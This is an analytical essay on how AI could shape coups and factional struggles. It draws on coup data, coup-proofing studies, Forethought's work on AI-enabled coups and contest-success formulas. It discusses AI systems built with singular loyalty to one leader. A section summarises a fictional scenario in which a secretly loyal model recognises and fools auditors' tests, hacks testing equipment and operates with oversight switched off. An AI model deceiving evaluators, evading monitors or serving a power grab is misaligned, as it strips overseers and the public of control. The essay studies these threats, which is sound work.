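# Coups and factional struggles when rival groups each command AI

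## Coups, coup-proofing and two ways AI could matter

In a coup d'état, soldiers, ministers or security chiefs try to take over the executive from inside the state, and others within the state either stop them or let it happen. Political scientists have studied coups for decades. AI risk researchers have recently begun to ask how a coup would go if the rival groups each had capable AI systems.

Suppose a palace guard of a few thousand protects the president in the capital, and a much larger army has its closest barracks an hour away. Each force has its own AI for drafting operational plans, breaking into computer networks and flying drones. If the guard's commander decides to seize power, does the guard need a better system than the army's, or only one that works? Much of the disagreement about AI and coups concerns this question, and the answer depends partly on what a coup involves.

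### What counts as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares fourteen earlier data sets and defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting chief executive. By this definition, Nepalese police who revolted over their food rations were mutineers, because they never challenged the prime minister. The Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979 does not count because foreigners carried it out, but the Iranian coup of 1953 does, because Iranians carried it out with CIA backing. The definition also excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. It does not require deaths, and most coups cause none. The plotters do not have to be soldiers either. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he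 lacked support in the army.

Powell and Thyne call a coup attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Of the 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded by this definition.

That figure covers only factions that moved in the open, presumably after judging that they had a fair chance, and leaves out those that were deterred by the odds. A separate registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, also tries to record conspiracies. It lists 281 of them between 1945 and early 2026, alongside 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts, though any such list omits conspiracies that nobody discovered. Coups still happen. Powell and Thyne, who still update their data, made a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

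In a self-coup, a leader already in office seizes unlawful powers. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their data, so the even odds above don't cover them. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted the decree down within hours. Weeks after his impeachment, Yoon used the presidential security forces, in effect a palace guard, to resist arrest. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the court confirmed a seven-year term for that resistance and related offences, while Yoon was appealing a life sentence for rebellion. Asia Times reported that self-coups have been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s, and that a third of all self-coup attempts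 by elected leaders since 1946 occurred in the past decade.

Some self-coups take years. In AXRP's 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, described how a head of state can fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. The guard in the opening case could use the same drones to turn on the president, which would be a coup, or to shut down parliament on the president's orders, which would be a self-coup.

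A faction here means any group within a state or company that can act together against other insiders, such as an army command or a circle of executives at an AI company. Factions' aims vary with how close they already are to power. Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, distinguish reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the ruling group, from regime-changing coups, which remove the ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders. Argentina's coups of the early 1970s were reshuffling coups that replaced only the heads of the junta. The officers who seized power in Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969 changed the regime by ending monarchies. Of 310 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, 117 were reshuffling and 193 were regime-changing.

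Members of the ruling coalition usually carry out reshuffling coups, and people with state posts but no real influence usually attempt regime-changing ones. Kim and Sudduth found that dictatorships with parties and legislatures had fewer reshuffling attempts, which fits their argument that such bodies give insiders a safer way to discipline a leader. They found no such effect on regime-changing coups.

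The distinction probably matters for AI too, though this is an inference and the study does not cover AI. A general who ousts a fellow junta member inherits ministries that keep running. A colonel from outside the coalition has to replace or frighten many of the people who run them, so he has more use for AI that can do their work.

### How rulers guard against coups

Coup-proofing is whatever a ruler does to discourage coup attempts or make them fail. The standard account is Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Hafez al-Asad then took power and still held it when Quinlivan wrote. Quinlivan traced the change in all three countries to five practices: filling sensitive posts through family, ethnic and religious ties; building a second army; having several security agencies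 watch the officers and one another; giving the regular military good but narrowly technical training; and funding all of it.

Loyal appointments come first because the other tools depend on them. Saddam Hussein used party files that recorded each member's tribe to put trusted men in key positions and sideline doubtful ones. But a ruler who trusts only a small community runs out of people, and Quinlivan calculated this limit for Syria. Alawites, the religious minority on which Asad relied, made up 12 per cent of Syrians, and about 11.4 per cent of Syrians were men aged 20 to 39. If every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, they would number 13.7 per thousand Syrians. American police number slightly more than 2 per thousand, but holding down a population in open conflict can take 20. AI that replaced soldiers or informers would ease the shortage of trusted people.

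Purges remove officers whom the ruler already distrusts. After its 1968 coup, Iraq's Baath Party replaced suspect army officers with party men. Syria's Baathists purged Sunni officers after 1963. Rotation is milder. The ruler keeps moving commanders between posts so that none builds a personal following. Rotation is a common tool, though not one of Quinlivan's five. The closest example in his study is Iraq's constant reshuffling of its security agencies and their staff.

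An agency that monitors officers can itself threaten the regime. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, who headed Iraq's only security agency, came close to overthrowing the government. He had little political support and his plot was badly organised, but his control of the sole agency nearly made up for both. The regime then created more agencies, including the Military Security Service, which had 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the armed forces. Giving a single body the best monitoring AI could create a similar risk, because it could plot with no comparable agency watching it.

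The tool closest to the opening case is counterbalancing, which means maintaining armed forces, called counterweights, that are outside the regular military's command and can resist it. Presidential guards and militias are typical, and Ülgül and Demir add border guards and secret police. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, Erica De Bruin's 2020 book found that counterweights make coups more likely to fail but do not deter attempts.

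Quinlivan argues that a counterweight must be large, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal units near the palace and other key sites. It need not match the whole army or be able to win a civil war. In 1998 Syria had nine regular armoured and mechanised divisions, while its Republican Guard and Special Forces made up two, which was plausibly enough because they were based beside Damascus.

The guard could be smaller than the army, which supports the case for sufficiency, but the same rulers made sure it was well armed. New Soviet T-72 tanks went first to the units around Damascus, and regular divisions at the front got used equipment. Quinlivan argues that a guard must carry the same class of weapons as the army, or officers will not take it into account, and that it must believe it can stand up to regular units.

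Technical training, the fourth practice on Quinlivan's list, affects officers' calculations about a coup. A well-trained officer who expects to fight the guard will want several times the guard's strength before moving. Recruiting more units requires more messages between conspirators, which gives the security services more chances to intercept one. On this argument, training makes officers better at war and more cautious about coups. AI's effect here is hard to predict. A planning system might let a plotter manage with fewer accomplices, or it might give the same discouraging estimate that a good staff officer would.

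Syria also came close to a direct test of one guard force against another. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that his brother Rifaat meant to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that had priority for T-72 tanks and formed the largest force in the capital. Asad brought in the Special Forces and parts of an armoured division to back the Republican Guard. From late February to the end of March 1984, the two sides faced each other in and around Damascus. Religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave Rifaat's units, and the confrontation ended when the brothers met and Rifaat gave way. Neither side had a clear advantage in equipment, and they deadlocked, as one would expect if coups need such an advantage. But a comparison of equipment would not have predicted how the deadlock ended, which depended on loyalty and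 the brothers' meeting.

The three regimes Quinlivan studied had all survived at the time, so it is hard to say how much the tools contributed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a later study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, is more sceptical. It argues that elaborate coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers more time, but that the underlying risk stays high.

The tools also weaken an army in war. In 1973 Syria kept its newest tanks with the guards and two reserve divisions, so the divisions that opened the attack on Israel went in without them. Egypt gave the same model to the brigades that led its assault. A ruler deciding whether to reserve the best AI for the palace guard would face a similar choice, and a serious foreign enemy would be a reason to give it to the army too.

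### Sufficient capability and edge

Sufficient capability is enough AI ability to do a task, regardless of how much others have. An edge is an advantage in AI ability over rivals who might resist. The guard's commander may need sufficient capability for some tasks and an edge for the rest.

For planning, an AI mostly just has to be good enough. The commander wants to know which army units could reach the palace before dawn and what to broadcast at six. Once a system can answer such questions well, a more capable one at army headquarters doesn't make the answers less useful unless it detects the plot. To break into the army's communications, however, the guard's AI has to find weaknesses before the army's AI finds and closes them. Whether the guard's drones need to be better than the army's depends on whether they meet opposition. A dozen drones sent to take an unguarded television station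 only have to work, but if the army's drones are waiting there, the guard's have to beat them.

The two ideas are therefore less distinct than their definitions imply. How much ability a coup needs depends on the defence, and a defender with good AI can increase that amount. Sufficiency is most plausible where the other side has no AI it can use in the few hours a coup may last.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson why other people would not use AI to stop a plot if AI helps the plotter. They discussed two answers. First, plotters might have exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most capable AI, which would give them an edge. Second, a head of state might decide whom the military's AI obeys. Davidson pointed out that a rival's software could then be just as good and still be useless, because the government controls the robots and nobody else can load anything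 onto them.

What a government worried about a coup should do depends on whether plotters need only a sufficiently capable AI system or an edge over their rivals. If a sufficiently capable system is enough, even a second-best one is dangerous in any faction's hands, and each new agency that gets one becomes another possible plotter. Locking up the best model would not help much. If plotters need an edge, rivals with similar systems can check each other, and the danger is that one faction's system pulls ahead. Giving the army, the guard and the police comparable AI would be a safeguard in this second case but reckless in the first.

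There are three competing views on the guard commander's question. The first is that AI above a certain level lets a faction take power even if its rivals have better AI. The second is that a faction needs better AI than any rivals that have weapons or technical means of their own. The third is that coups depend on who holds which post and whom everyone expects to win, so differences in capability rarely decide the outcome.

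The evidence on coups predates advanced AI. No faction has yet won or lost a coup because of AI, so any lesson about it drawn from Quinlivan's evidence on tanks or Powell and Thyne's 457 coup attempts is extrapolation. The record is thinnest for rich democracies, and only 12 of the 457 attempts took place in Europe. Davidson, who thinks AI-enabled coups are a serious danger, accepts that mature democracies have held up well against military coups but is less confident about their resistance to self-coups.

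## The view that enough capability is enough

On the first view, the guard's commander doesn't need to worry about the army's software. The commander only needs machines that work and take orders from nobody else.

The most developed argument for this view is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Much of the paper is about AI that only a few people have, but its argument about obedience doesn't require such a lead. Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse them, and AI could replace those people with systems that won't refuse. Since small forces have carried out successful coups, a plotter might need to replace only some of those people. The paper deals with AI that beats top human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. The level of capability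 required is therefore high, even if rivals have reached it too.

### People who can refuse

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin raised with Davidson the cliché that no person rules alone. Even Vladimir Putin can't personally collect Russia's taxes or hold the army's guns. A ruler has to keep many people cooperating, and they may decide that someone else would serve them better. Davidson and his co-authors also say that human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

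South Korea's failed martial law of December 2024 shows how that check can work. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, names the officers who refused or stalled. President Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. Helicopters carrying troops to the National Assembly needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and at 22:46 Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it because he got no clear answer about the purpose of the flight. He refused three times in all, which delayed the troops by 40 minutes, and they arrived at 23:40. By 01:02 enough lawmakers had reached the building to pass a resolution demanding an end to martial law.

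Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Soldiers went to the commission anyway, but The Korea Times (2024) reported that they passed the time eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, and no servers left the building. The army's 1st Corps sent no troops after its legal director reported that the order was illegal, though other corps did send troops.

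Some refusals were only partial. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, ignored an order to arrest lawmakers but sent police to the Assembly. He later received a 12-year sentence, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

It is debatable how much soldiers' reluctance contributed to the failure of martial law in South Korea in 2024. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers as crucial. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* stresses the role of citizens who stood in front of armoured vehicles, and suggests that the arrests might have succeeded without them. Some of what looked like principled refusal may also have been confusion. In The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist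 unreasonable orders*, a former senior officer of the Special Warfare Command complained that the troops had orders but no clear plan or purpose.

The operation itself was also somewhat restrained. According to Just Security, the trial court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 took into account that the plan was not very sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force. Soldiers with a clear plan and orders to shoot would have faced a harder choice, and it is hard to know how many would have refused.

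Still, nobody had to defeat Yoon's troops in battle. The Assembly had no army, and its resolution had force because soldiers and officials treated it as binding. They might have ignored it, as a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

### Forces that obey one person

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group above law and institution. Forethought's paper applies the idea to armies under the name of a flawed command structure. Developers build autonomous military systems that give too much weight to one individual's orders, and that individual eventually orders a coup. (Loyalty that the developers hide is a separate danger.)

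The people who set up such a structure need not be plotting anything. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so they have an ordinary reason to want the machines to obey them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military facing a foreign rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations.

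The obvious remedy, having the machines refuse illegal orders, would sometimes require them to overrule a commander who insists that an order is lawful, and militaries may not trust them to do that. When the paper came out, military AI followed instructions and left questions of legality to its human operators. A leader could also use AI to draft justifications that the machines would accept.

None of this requires the president to have a better model than anyone else, since rivals can't load their own software onto the robots.

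The same goes for government offices, where civil servants can delay, refuse orders or go to the press. Forethought is particularly worried about loyal AI replacing them in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Governments also have legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. For this slower kind of self-coup, an AI that can competently prepare a tax case is good enough, whatever AI the defendant has.

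Today's armies are far from fully automated, but the danger may begin before they are. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes an army as a network in which each level breaks an order into smaller orders and passes them down. "Take and hold this island" eventually becomes an instruction to steer one ship to one set of coordinates. The system works because people at each level normally obey. As a safeguard, any of them can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it as manifestly unlawful.

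Torges argues that automation removes the people who might hesitate to carry out orders, one level at a time. In the "loyal wingman" designs that the US Air Force is pursuing, a single crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. A drone mothership could then take a broad objective and divide the work among a swarm, which removes the person who used to coordinate the drones. In principle, this can continue until one person commands a network that carries out every order. Torges measures the risk by how few points in the network control a decisive share of the force, a number that by default falls with each person removed.

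Suppose 2,500 soldiers serve under 25 captains, five colonels and a general, and a plotter needs three-fifths of the force. About 1,500 soldiers, any of whom may refuse, must then cooperate, along with their officers. If drones replace the soldiers, 15 captains control enough of the force. If software also does the captains' work, three colonels are enough. If it does the colonels' work too, only the general is left. Even if the drones are the same model at every stage, the plot gets easier because there are fewer people to recruit and fewer who might report it.

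Torges doesn't think that armies must end up like this, and borrows safeguards from nuclear command to prevent it. But the default is worrying because it could remove the human delays that made Seoul reassuring. If Yoon had commanded singularly loyal machines, Colonel Kim could have delayed the helicopters only if a person still controlled the airspace and the aircraft waited for permission. Without the delay, the helicopters would have arrived at about 23:00, two hours before the vote. Robots sent to the election commission would not have stopped for noodles, as the soldiers did.

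The machines would also have followed any limits on force in their orders, and they would not have improved a poor plan unless asked. The larger difference would have come after the Assembly voted at 01:02. The human troops then withdrew, but machines that answered only to Yoon would have stayed until he recalled them, and the resolution might have had as little effect as the one in 1952.

Machines that put the law first could have refused everywhere at once, including in the corps that did send troops, but it is less clear that they would have recognised the order as illegal. The South Korean constitution allows for martial law, and the criminal court convicted Yoon over how he used that power more than 14 months later. The military's lawyers concluded that night that the order was illegal, but a system trained to give the president the benefit of the doubt might not have.

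Prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024, as part of his scheme, to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). People presumably launched those drones, and some may have thought the flight was an ordinary mission. Human reluctance is a weaker check when the people carrying out an order can't tell what it is for.

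### A few battalions

A plotter may not need to control the whole army. Forethought argues that partial automation could be dangerous because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a few might total two or three thousand people, about the size of the palace guard in the opening case. On this argument, a commander has enough force for a coup if machines can do the work of that many soldiers and all the machines obey the commander.

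A president could assemble such a force by misusing military procurement to build a personal guard of machines, or an officer could command the first units that the army automates. The rest of the army might still consist entirely of human soldiers who could refuse an illegal order. But their refusal protects the government only if the plotter needs them. Otherwise, they have to leave their barracks and fight, which is harder than refusing.

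Loyal AI systems could also help a new ruler hold on after a coup. The ruler has to keep the electricity and the ministries running, and civilians usually resist a usurper through strikes and mass disobedience. AI systems could make this resistance much less effective by doing the strikers' jobs.

The precedent is weaker than it sounds because it depends on other forces staying out. A few battalions don't usually win by being able to beat everyone else. Where others resisted, the small force may well have been among the roughly half of coup attempts that failed. Coups are also rare in mature democracies, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. Automating three battalions removes the obstacle of soldiers' loyalty within those battalions but doesn't change the loyalty of soldiers elsewhere.

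A robot force might make human units more willing to fight. Officers often hesitate to fire on fellow soldiers, which can help a coup as well as hinder one. They would be less reluctant to destroy a column of robots. But robots may also frighten a human unit into staying put, particularly if its officers don't know how many there are. No past coup shows which effect would be stronger.

### Fewer people with stronger software

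A newer argument, from 2026, doesn't depend on robots. It starts from Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. If comparable abilities spread to other companies and then to models that anyone can download, attacking a state's computer systems would take fewer people and less expertise, so a smaller coalition could disrupt a state.

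This argument depends largely on timing. A handful of people could not hold a capital by hacking it, but they might black out communications during a disputed election or in the first hours of a constitutional crisis. They wouldn't need the best model in the country to do this, only one good enough to get into a few important systems at the right time.

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic gave companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access to Mythos so they could find and fix weaknesses before similar tools spread. That helps, but an attacker who can choose when to strike needs only a few unfixed systems.

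A bigger difficulty is that disruption doesn't put anyone in office. After the telephones are cut off, somebody still has to enter the palace and get officials to obey. A blackout could even hurt the plotters. In Seoul, it might have kept lawmakers from hearing that they had to hurry to the Assembly, but it could also have blocked some of Yoon's orders, which he was giving by telephone. Cyber tools that reduce the number of people a coup needs are therefore most dangerous when some of the plotters already command troops, because a few hours of confusion may keep other units in barracks.

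### Turning software into armed force

All of this assumes that AI ability can be turned into physical force. Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that this is much harder than people in AI safety tend to think. The paper is about rogue AI, meaning systems that act against everyone's wishes and use military force to overthrow governments. It doesn't cover coups, but a human plotter would face several of the same obstacles.

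The main objection to this view is the amount of military equipment that AI doesn't run. The US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its thousands of aircraft and tanks are mostly locked up, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI. People have to switch the small ones on and load the larger ones onto catapults.

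Armies also replace equipment slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler grants that each obstacle could be overcome, but argues that a takeover is improbable because it has to overcome all of them, and that this would take long enough for the world to notice.

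Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher whose account Steckler quotes and disputes, expects the dependence to arise differently. Cotra expects AI companies to hand more and more of their work to agents until a rogue group of them controls both the company and the development of later systems. By then governments and militaries may rely fully on those systems, which would make it possible to seize hard power. Torges, writing ten days before Steckler, suggests that armies might allow this because autonomous systems don't tire or panic, and because a military may feel it has to adopt them once an adversary has.

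Recent practice partly supports both sides. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe AI as central to American warfighting after Operation Epic Fury, in which US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. That was quick adoption for an institution that still used floppy disks until 2019. But Maven is a software platform, and putting a model into a headquarters is much easier than replacing the crews who load and launch the drones. The sufficiency argument requires replacing those crews, and Steckler's evidence on that point is strong. For now, a guard commander with excellent AI would still need many people to launch the drones.

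Other parts of Steckler's case apply less well to coups, which don't require several of the improbable events in his argument. A rogue AI would have to seek power and get into locked equipment from outside. A human plotter already has the motive, and an officer also has the keys and the crews. The 750 overseas bases don't matter much either, since troops in Germany or Japan can't defend Washington on the first night.

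One unit can also change quickly while the army as a whole changes slowly. A ruler who feared the regular army could give autonomous weapons to the palace guard first, as Syria did with its new tanks, and automate 2,000 guards decades before anyone automated two million troops. That would be harder to arrange in a democracy with a suspicious legislature, where Steckler's expectation that people would notice is more convincing.

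### If another force can act

Even if the guard gets machines that work and obey, the commander still has to assume that nobody else with comparable force will intervene. Yoon's opponents had no such force, so we can't learn from South Korea what happens when opponents do. Torges's measure depends on the same assumption, because whether a share of the force is "decisive" depends on who controls the rest. Two thousand armed robots might be decisive against a parliament and a few hundred police, but hopeless against an armoured division that intervened.

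Forethought concedes a similar point. According to its paper, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the AI capabilities most useful for seizing power, because different actors could keep one another in check. This seriously limits the claim that capability alone is enough. But wide access wouldn't solve the problem of the flawed command structure, where any check has to come from people who can use force or cut off the machines' power, fuel or communications.

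Such people would also have to act in time. An army an hour away with better AI could lose if its general spends the night consulting lawyers about who is in charge, or if the president is behind the coup and the army's machines take the president's orders. In both cases the guard wins with AI that is merely good enough. If the general gives the order at midnight and the army's machines obey, the guard's drones will have to fight them.

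## The view that a faction needs an edge over its rivals

Once the army sends its machines to fight, the guard commander needs more than a working AI system, because the army has one too. On the second view, the outcome then depends on whose AI is better.

Forethought expects factions with equal access to AI to keep one another in check, but worries about what a few people could do with a large lead. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else might find weaknesses in many of the army's autonomous systems at once, disable some and take over the others. This would be easier if a single leading AI project had designed most of those systems, because the systems might share code and therefore flaws.

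A lead could also help plotters arm themselves. Building a private army is normally slow and takes many workers, which makes it hard to hide. Forethought thinks the leading project's AI could do more military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years, and automated factories could then make the weapons without workers who might report it. Secret loyalties are also easier to hide from auditors with weaker AI.

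Rivals with comparable AI could spoil these plans by repairing the weaknesses before the attack or recognising what the factory was for. Forethought suggests that projects of similar ability could have their systems monitor one another wherever the stakes are high, but thinks this stops working once one project is far ahead.

Even a modest lead in capability might create a dangerous dependence if it is enough to make most people choose the same AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military can choose among several AI advisers, and most officers pick the most capable one. Plotters then hack it and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support.

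Forethought doesn't think a lead is strictly necessary. It considers the risk significantly higher if one project develops the most advanced AI, but still serious if several companies are about equal, because executives and officials could exploit their positions.

### A company with a commanding lead

Alex Kastner describes such a lead in detail in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 story from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios. The chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside. He has a copy of the company's AI secretly train the next model to be loyal to him, and that model passes that loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5.

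One of the assumptions Kastner lists behind the plot is that a single company and country have a commanding lead. Kastner writes that if several teams stay "within arm's reach of each other", it becomes harder for one group to act alone against government and civil society.

OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, but their weaker systems still compete for influence and limit what Agent-5 can do without being detected. The chief executive therefore removes the competition by political means. Agent-5 helps persuade the government to merge the country's AI computing power into one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the rival companies are suspicious and get permission to test Agent-5 with their own AI, but Agent-5 recognises the tests, fools them and hacks the testing equipment. The lead matters most at this point, because auditors with equally good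 AI might have ended the plot.

The lead matters much less at the beginning. OpenBrain's internal monitors run on Agent-2 and Agent-3. The chief executive's assistant is also a copy of Agent-3, so it is no more capable than the best of them. The chief executive gets past the monitors by using his authority. On the pretext of hunting for spies, he asks a few submissive employees for the access he lacks, and his AI copies start work with oversight switched off.

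China's AI is also weaker than OpenBrain's in the story, but China does much better than the rival companies. It negotiates with the chief executive over dividing Earth and space into spheres of influence. Kastner thinks a complete world takeover would be more likely if Agent-5 were much more powerful than the Chinese system and defence were not much easier than attack. So a lead big enough to beat rival companies may be too small to defeat an opponent with its own weapons and government.

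Kastner's story is fiction and can't tell us how likely its events are. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. One reader asked for a version with two or three roughly equal companies, only some of them run by power-hungry people. That version would better test whether rivals can check each other, because in the original the rivals are already behind when they start to resist.

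### Putting numbers on an edge

How large would a lead have to be? Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, which are formulas that turn two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. Gordon Tullock devised the best-known one to study rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win favours such as a monopoly. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers wars, lawsuits and strikes. With an allowance for the advantage of defending, the formula is:

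p = a^m / (a^m + (d × b)^m)

In the formula, p is the attacker's chance of winning a fight, a is the attacker's capability, b is the defender's capability, and d is the defender's advantage. The sign ^ means "to the power of". If d is 1, defending brings no benefit. If d is 2, each unit of the defender's capability counts double, as it might for troops behind walls or engineers who know their own network.

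The remaining symbol, m, stands for decisiveness, or how strongly a given edge changes the odds. Hirshleifer first called it the "mass effect parameter" and later, in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), the "decisiveness parameter". The outcome is almost a lottery when m is close to zero, but as m becomes extremely large, the side with more effective capability almost always wins.

Suppose the guard attacks with AI 10 per cent more capable than the army's, and defending brings no advantage. At m = 10, the guard's capability counts as 1.1^10, or about 2.59, against 1 for the army. The guard's chance of winning is 2.59 divided by 3.59, or 72 per cent. The table gives the result for other values, all invented for illustration.

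| Decisiveness (m) | Guard's chance with a 10% edge, d = 1 | Guard's chance with a 10% edge, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 35% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 99% | practically 0% |

Without a defender's advantage, the same edge can barely change a faction's chance of winning or make victory almost certain, depending on m. Nobody has measured m for AI, but Hwang estimated it for ordinary forces by fitting contest success functions to battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. In the ratio form used here, the estimates are about 0.7 for the earlier battles and 3.4 for the later ones. A 10 per cent edge gives a 52 per cent chance of winning at the first value and 58 per cent at the second. If fights between AI-equipped forces resemble past battles, small leads won't decide many of them.

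Hacking contests might have low decisiveness as well. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe a research tournament in which each firm makes a number of independent attempts at a design and the firm with the best result wins. Each firm's chance of winning follows the formula above with m = 1. If the guard's AI makes 110 attempts to find the most useful flaw in a network and the army's AI makes 100 equally good attempts, the guard has a 110 in 210 chance, or 52 per cent, of making the best find. But a better AI may also make better attempts. If the army's AI can't find some flaws at all, extra attempts won't help, and a lead could be worth far more.

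### The advantage of defending

The right-hand column of the table shows why second-best AI may be enough to stop a coup. When d is 2, the guard needs AI twice as capable as the army's to have even odds. If the army's AI is only 60 per cent as capable as the guard's and m is 10, the guard wins about 14 per cent of the time. High decisiveness favours whichever side is stronger after the defender's advantage is counted, which may not be the side with the better AI.

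That result depends on how one represents defence. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) give a version in which the defender's advantage multiplies its odds of winning instead of its capability. If defending doubles the odds, at m = 1 the attacker still needs twice the defender's capability for an even chance of winning, but at m = 10 it needs only 7 per cent more. Defence protects a faction with second-best AI much better if it hinders everything the attacker tries than if it only improves the faction's odds in an otherwise even fight.

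It is also unclear who the defender is in a coup. If the palace guard, which is already there, seizes the palace before the army arrives, the army has to attack and the guard gets the defender's advantage, d. With d at 2, the guard would have even odds with AI half as capable as the army's. This advantage can therefore help plotters win with inferior AI if they move quickly.

A deadlock usually helps whoever is in office. The formula above always produces a winner, so it leaves out deadlocks like the month-long standoff between the Asad brothers' forces in Damascus in 1984. Jia and colleagues discuss versions that allow for a draw by adding a constant to the bottom of the fraction. If the constant and the two sides' terms are all equal, each side wins a third of the time and the remaining third are draws. A president who stays in office after a draw would then survive two times out of three,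 without having better AI than the plotters.

### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula is a ratio form, because only the ratio of the two sides' strengths affects the odds. Hirshleifer proposed a difference form, in which the size of the gap counts instead:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (b − a)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and k plays the same role as m. With k at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer often uses in his examples, a side with 110 units of strength against 100 wins 60 per cent of the time, and a side with 1,100 against 1,000 wins 98 per cent. In the ratio form, the odds are the same in both cases. The choice of form matters for AI because capabilities keep growing. If the guard and the army both improve tenfold and the guard stays 10 per cent ahead, its chances stay the same in the ratio form but rise sharply in the difference form.

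Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit fights on uniform ground with full information, and the difference form to suit fights with refuges, poor information and tired or distracted victors. A coup at night in a capital city seems closer to the second kind of fight. Under the difference form, a side with no strength at all still has a small chance of winning, about 2 per cent against a side with 100 units, whereas under the ratio form it is certain to lose. Hwang found no consensus on which form is better.

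Ewerhart writes that, according to accounts of military practice, extra forces should bring rising returns until they match the enemy's and falling returns after that. The difference form reproduces this pattern, and the ratio form comes close when m is high. Under this pattern, an improvement is worth most when the two sides are nearly level. Factions with almost equal AI would keep each other in check, but each would also gain a great deal by secretly getting slightly ahead.

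### Capability is not one number

"Ten per cent more capable" doesn't have an agreed meaning for AI. The guard's system may be better than the army's at finding software flaws and worse at flying drones. The army may have a slightly weaker model but enough computing power to run a hundred times as many copies. A test score 10 per cent higher doesn't necessarily mean 10 per cent more ability to win a conflict.

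AI is also only one part of a force. Jia and Skaperdas treat military capacity as the product of many inputs, including soldiers, technicians and weapons. They reproduce estimates of what helped attackers win battles from 1600 onwards. An advantage in leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, compared with 27 for morale, 26 for intelligence, 20 for logistics and 14 for surprise. An advantage in technology had no detectable effect.

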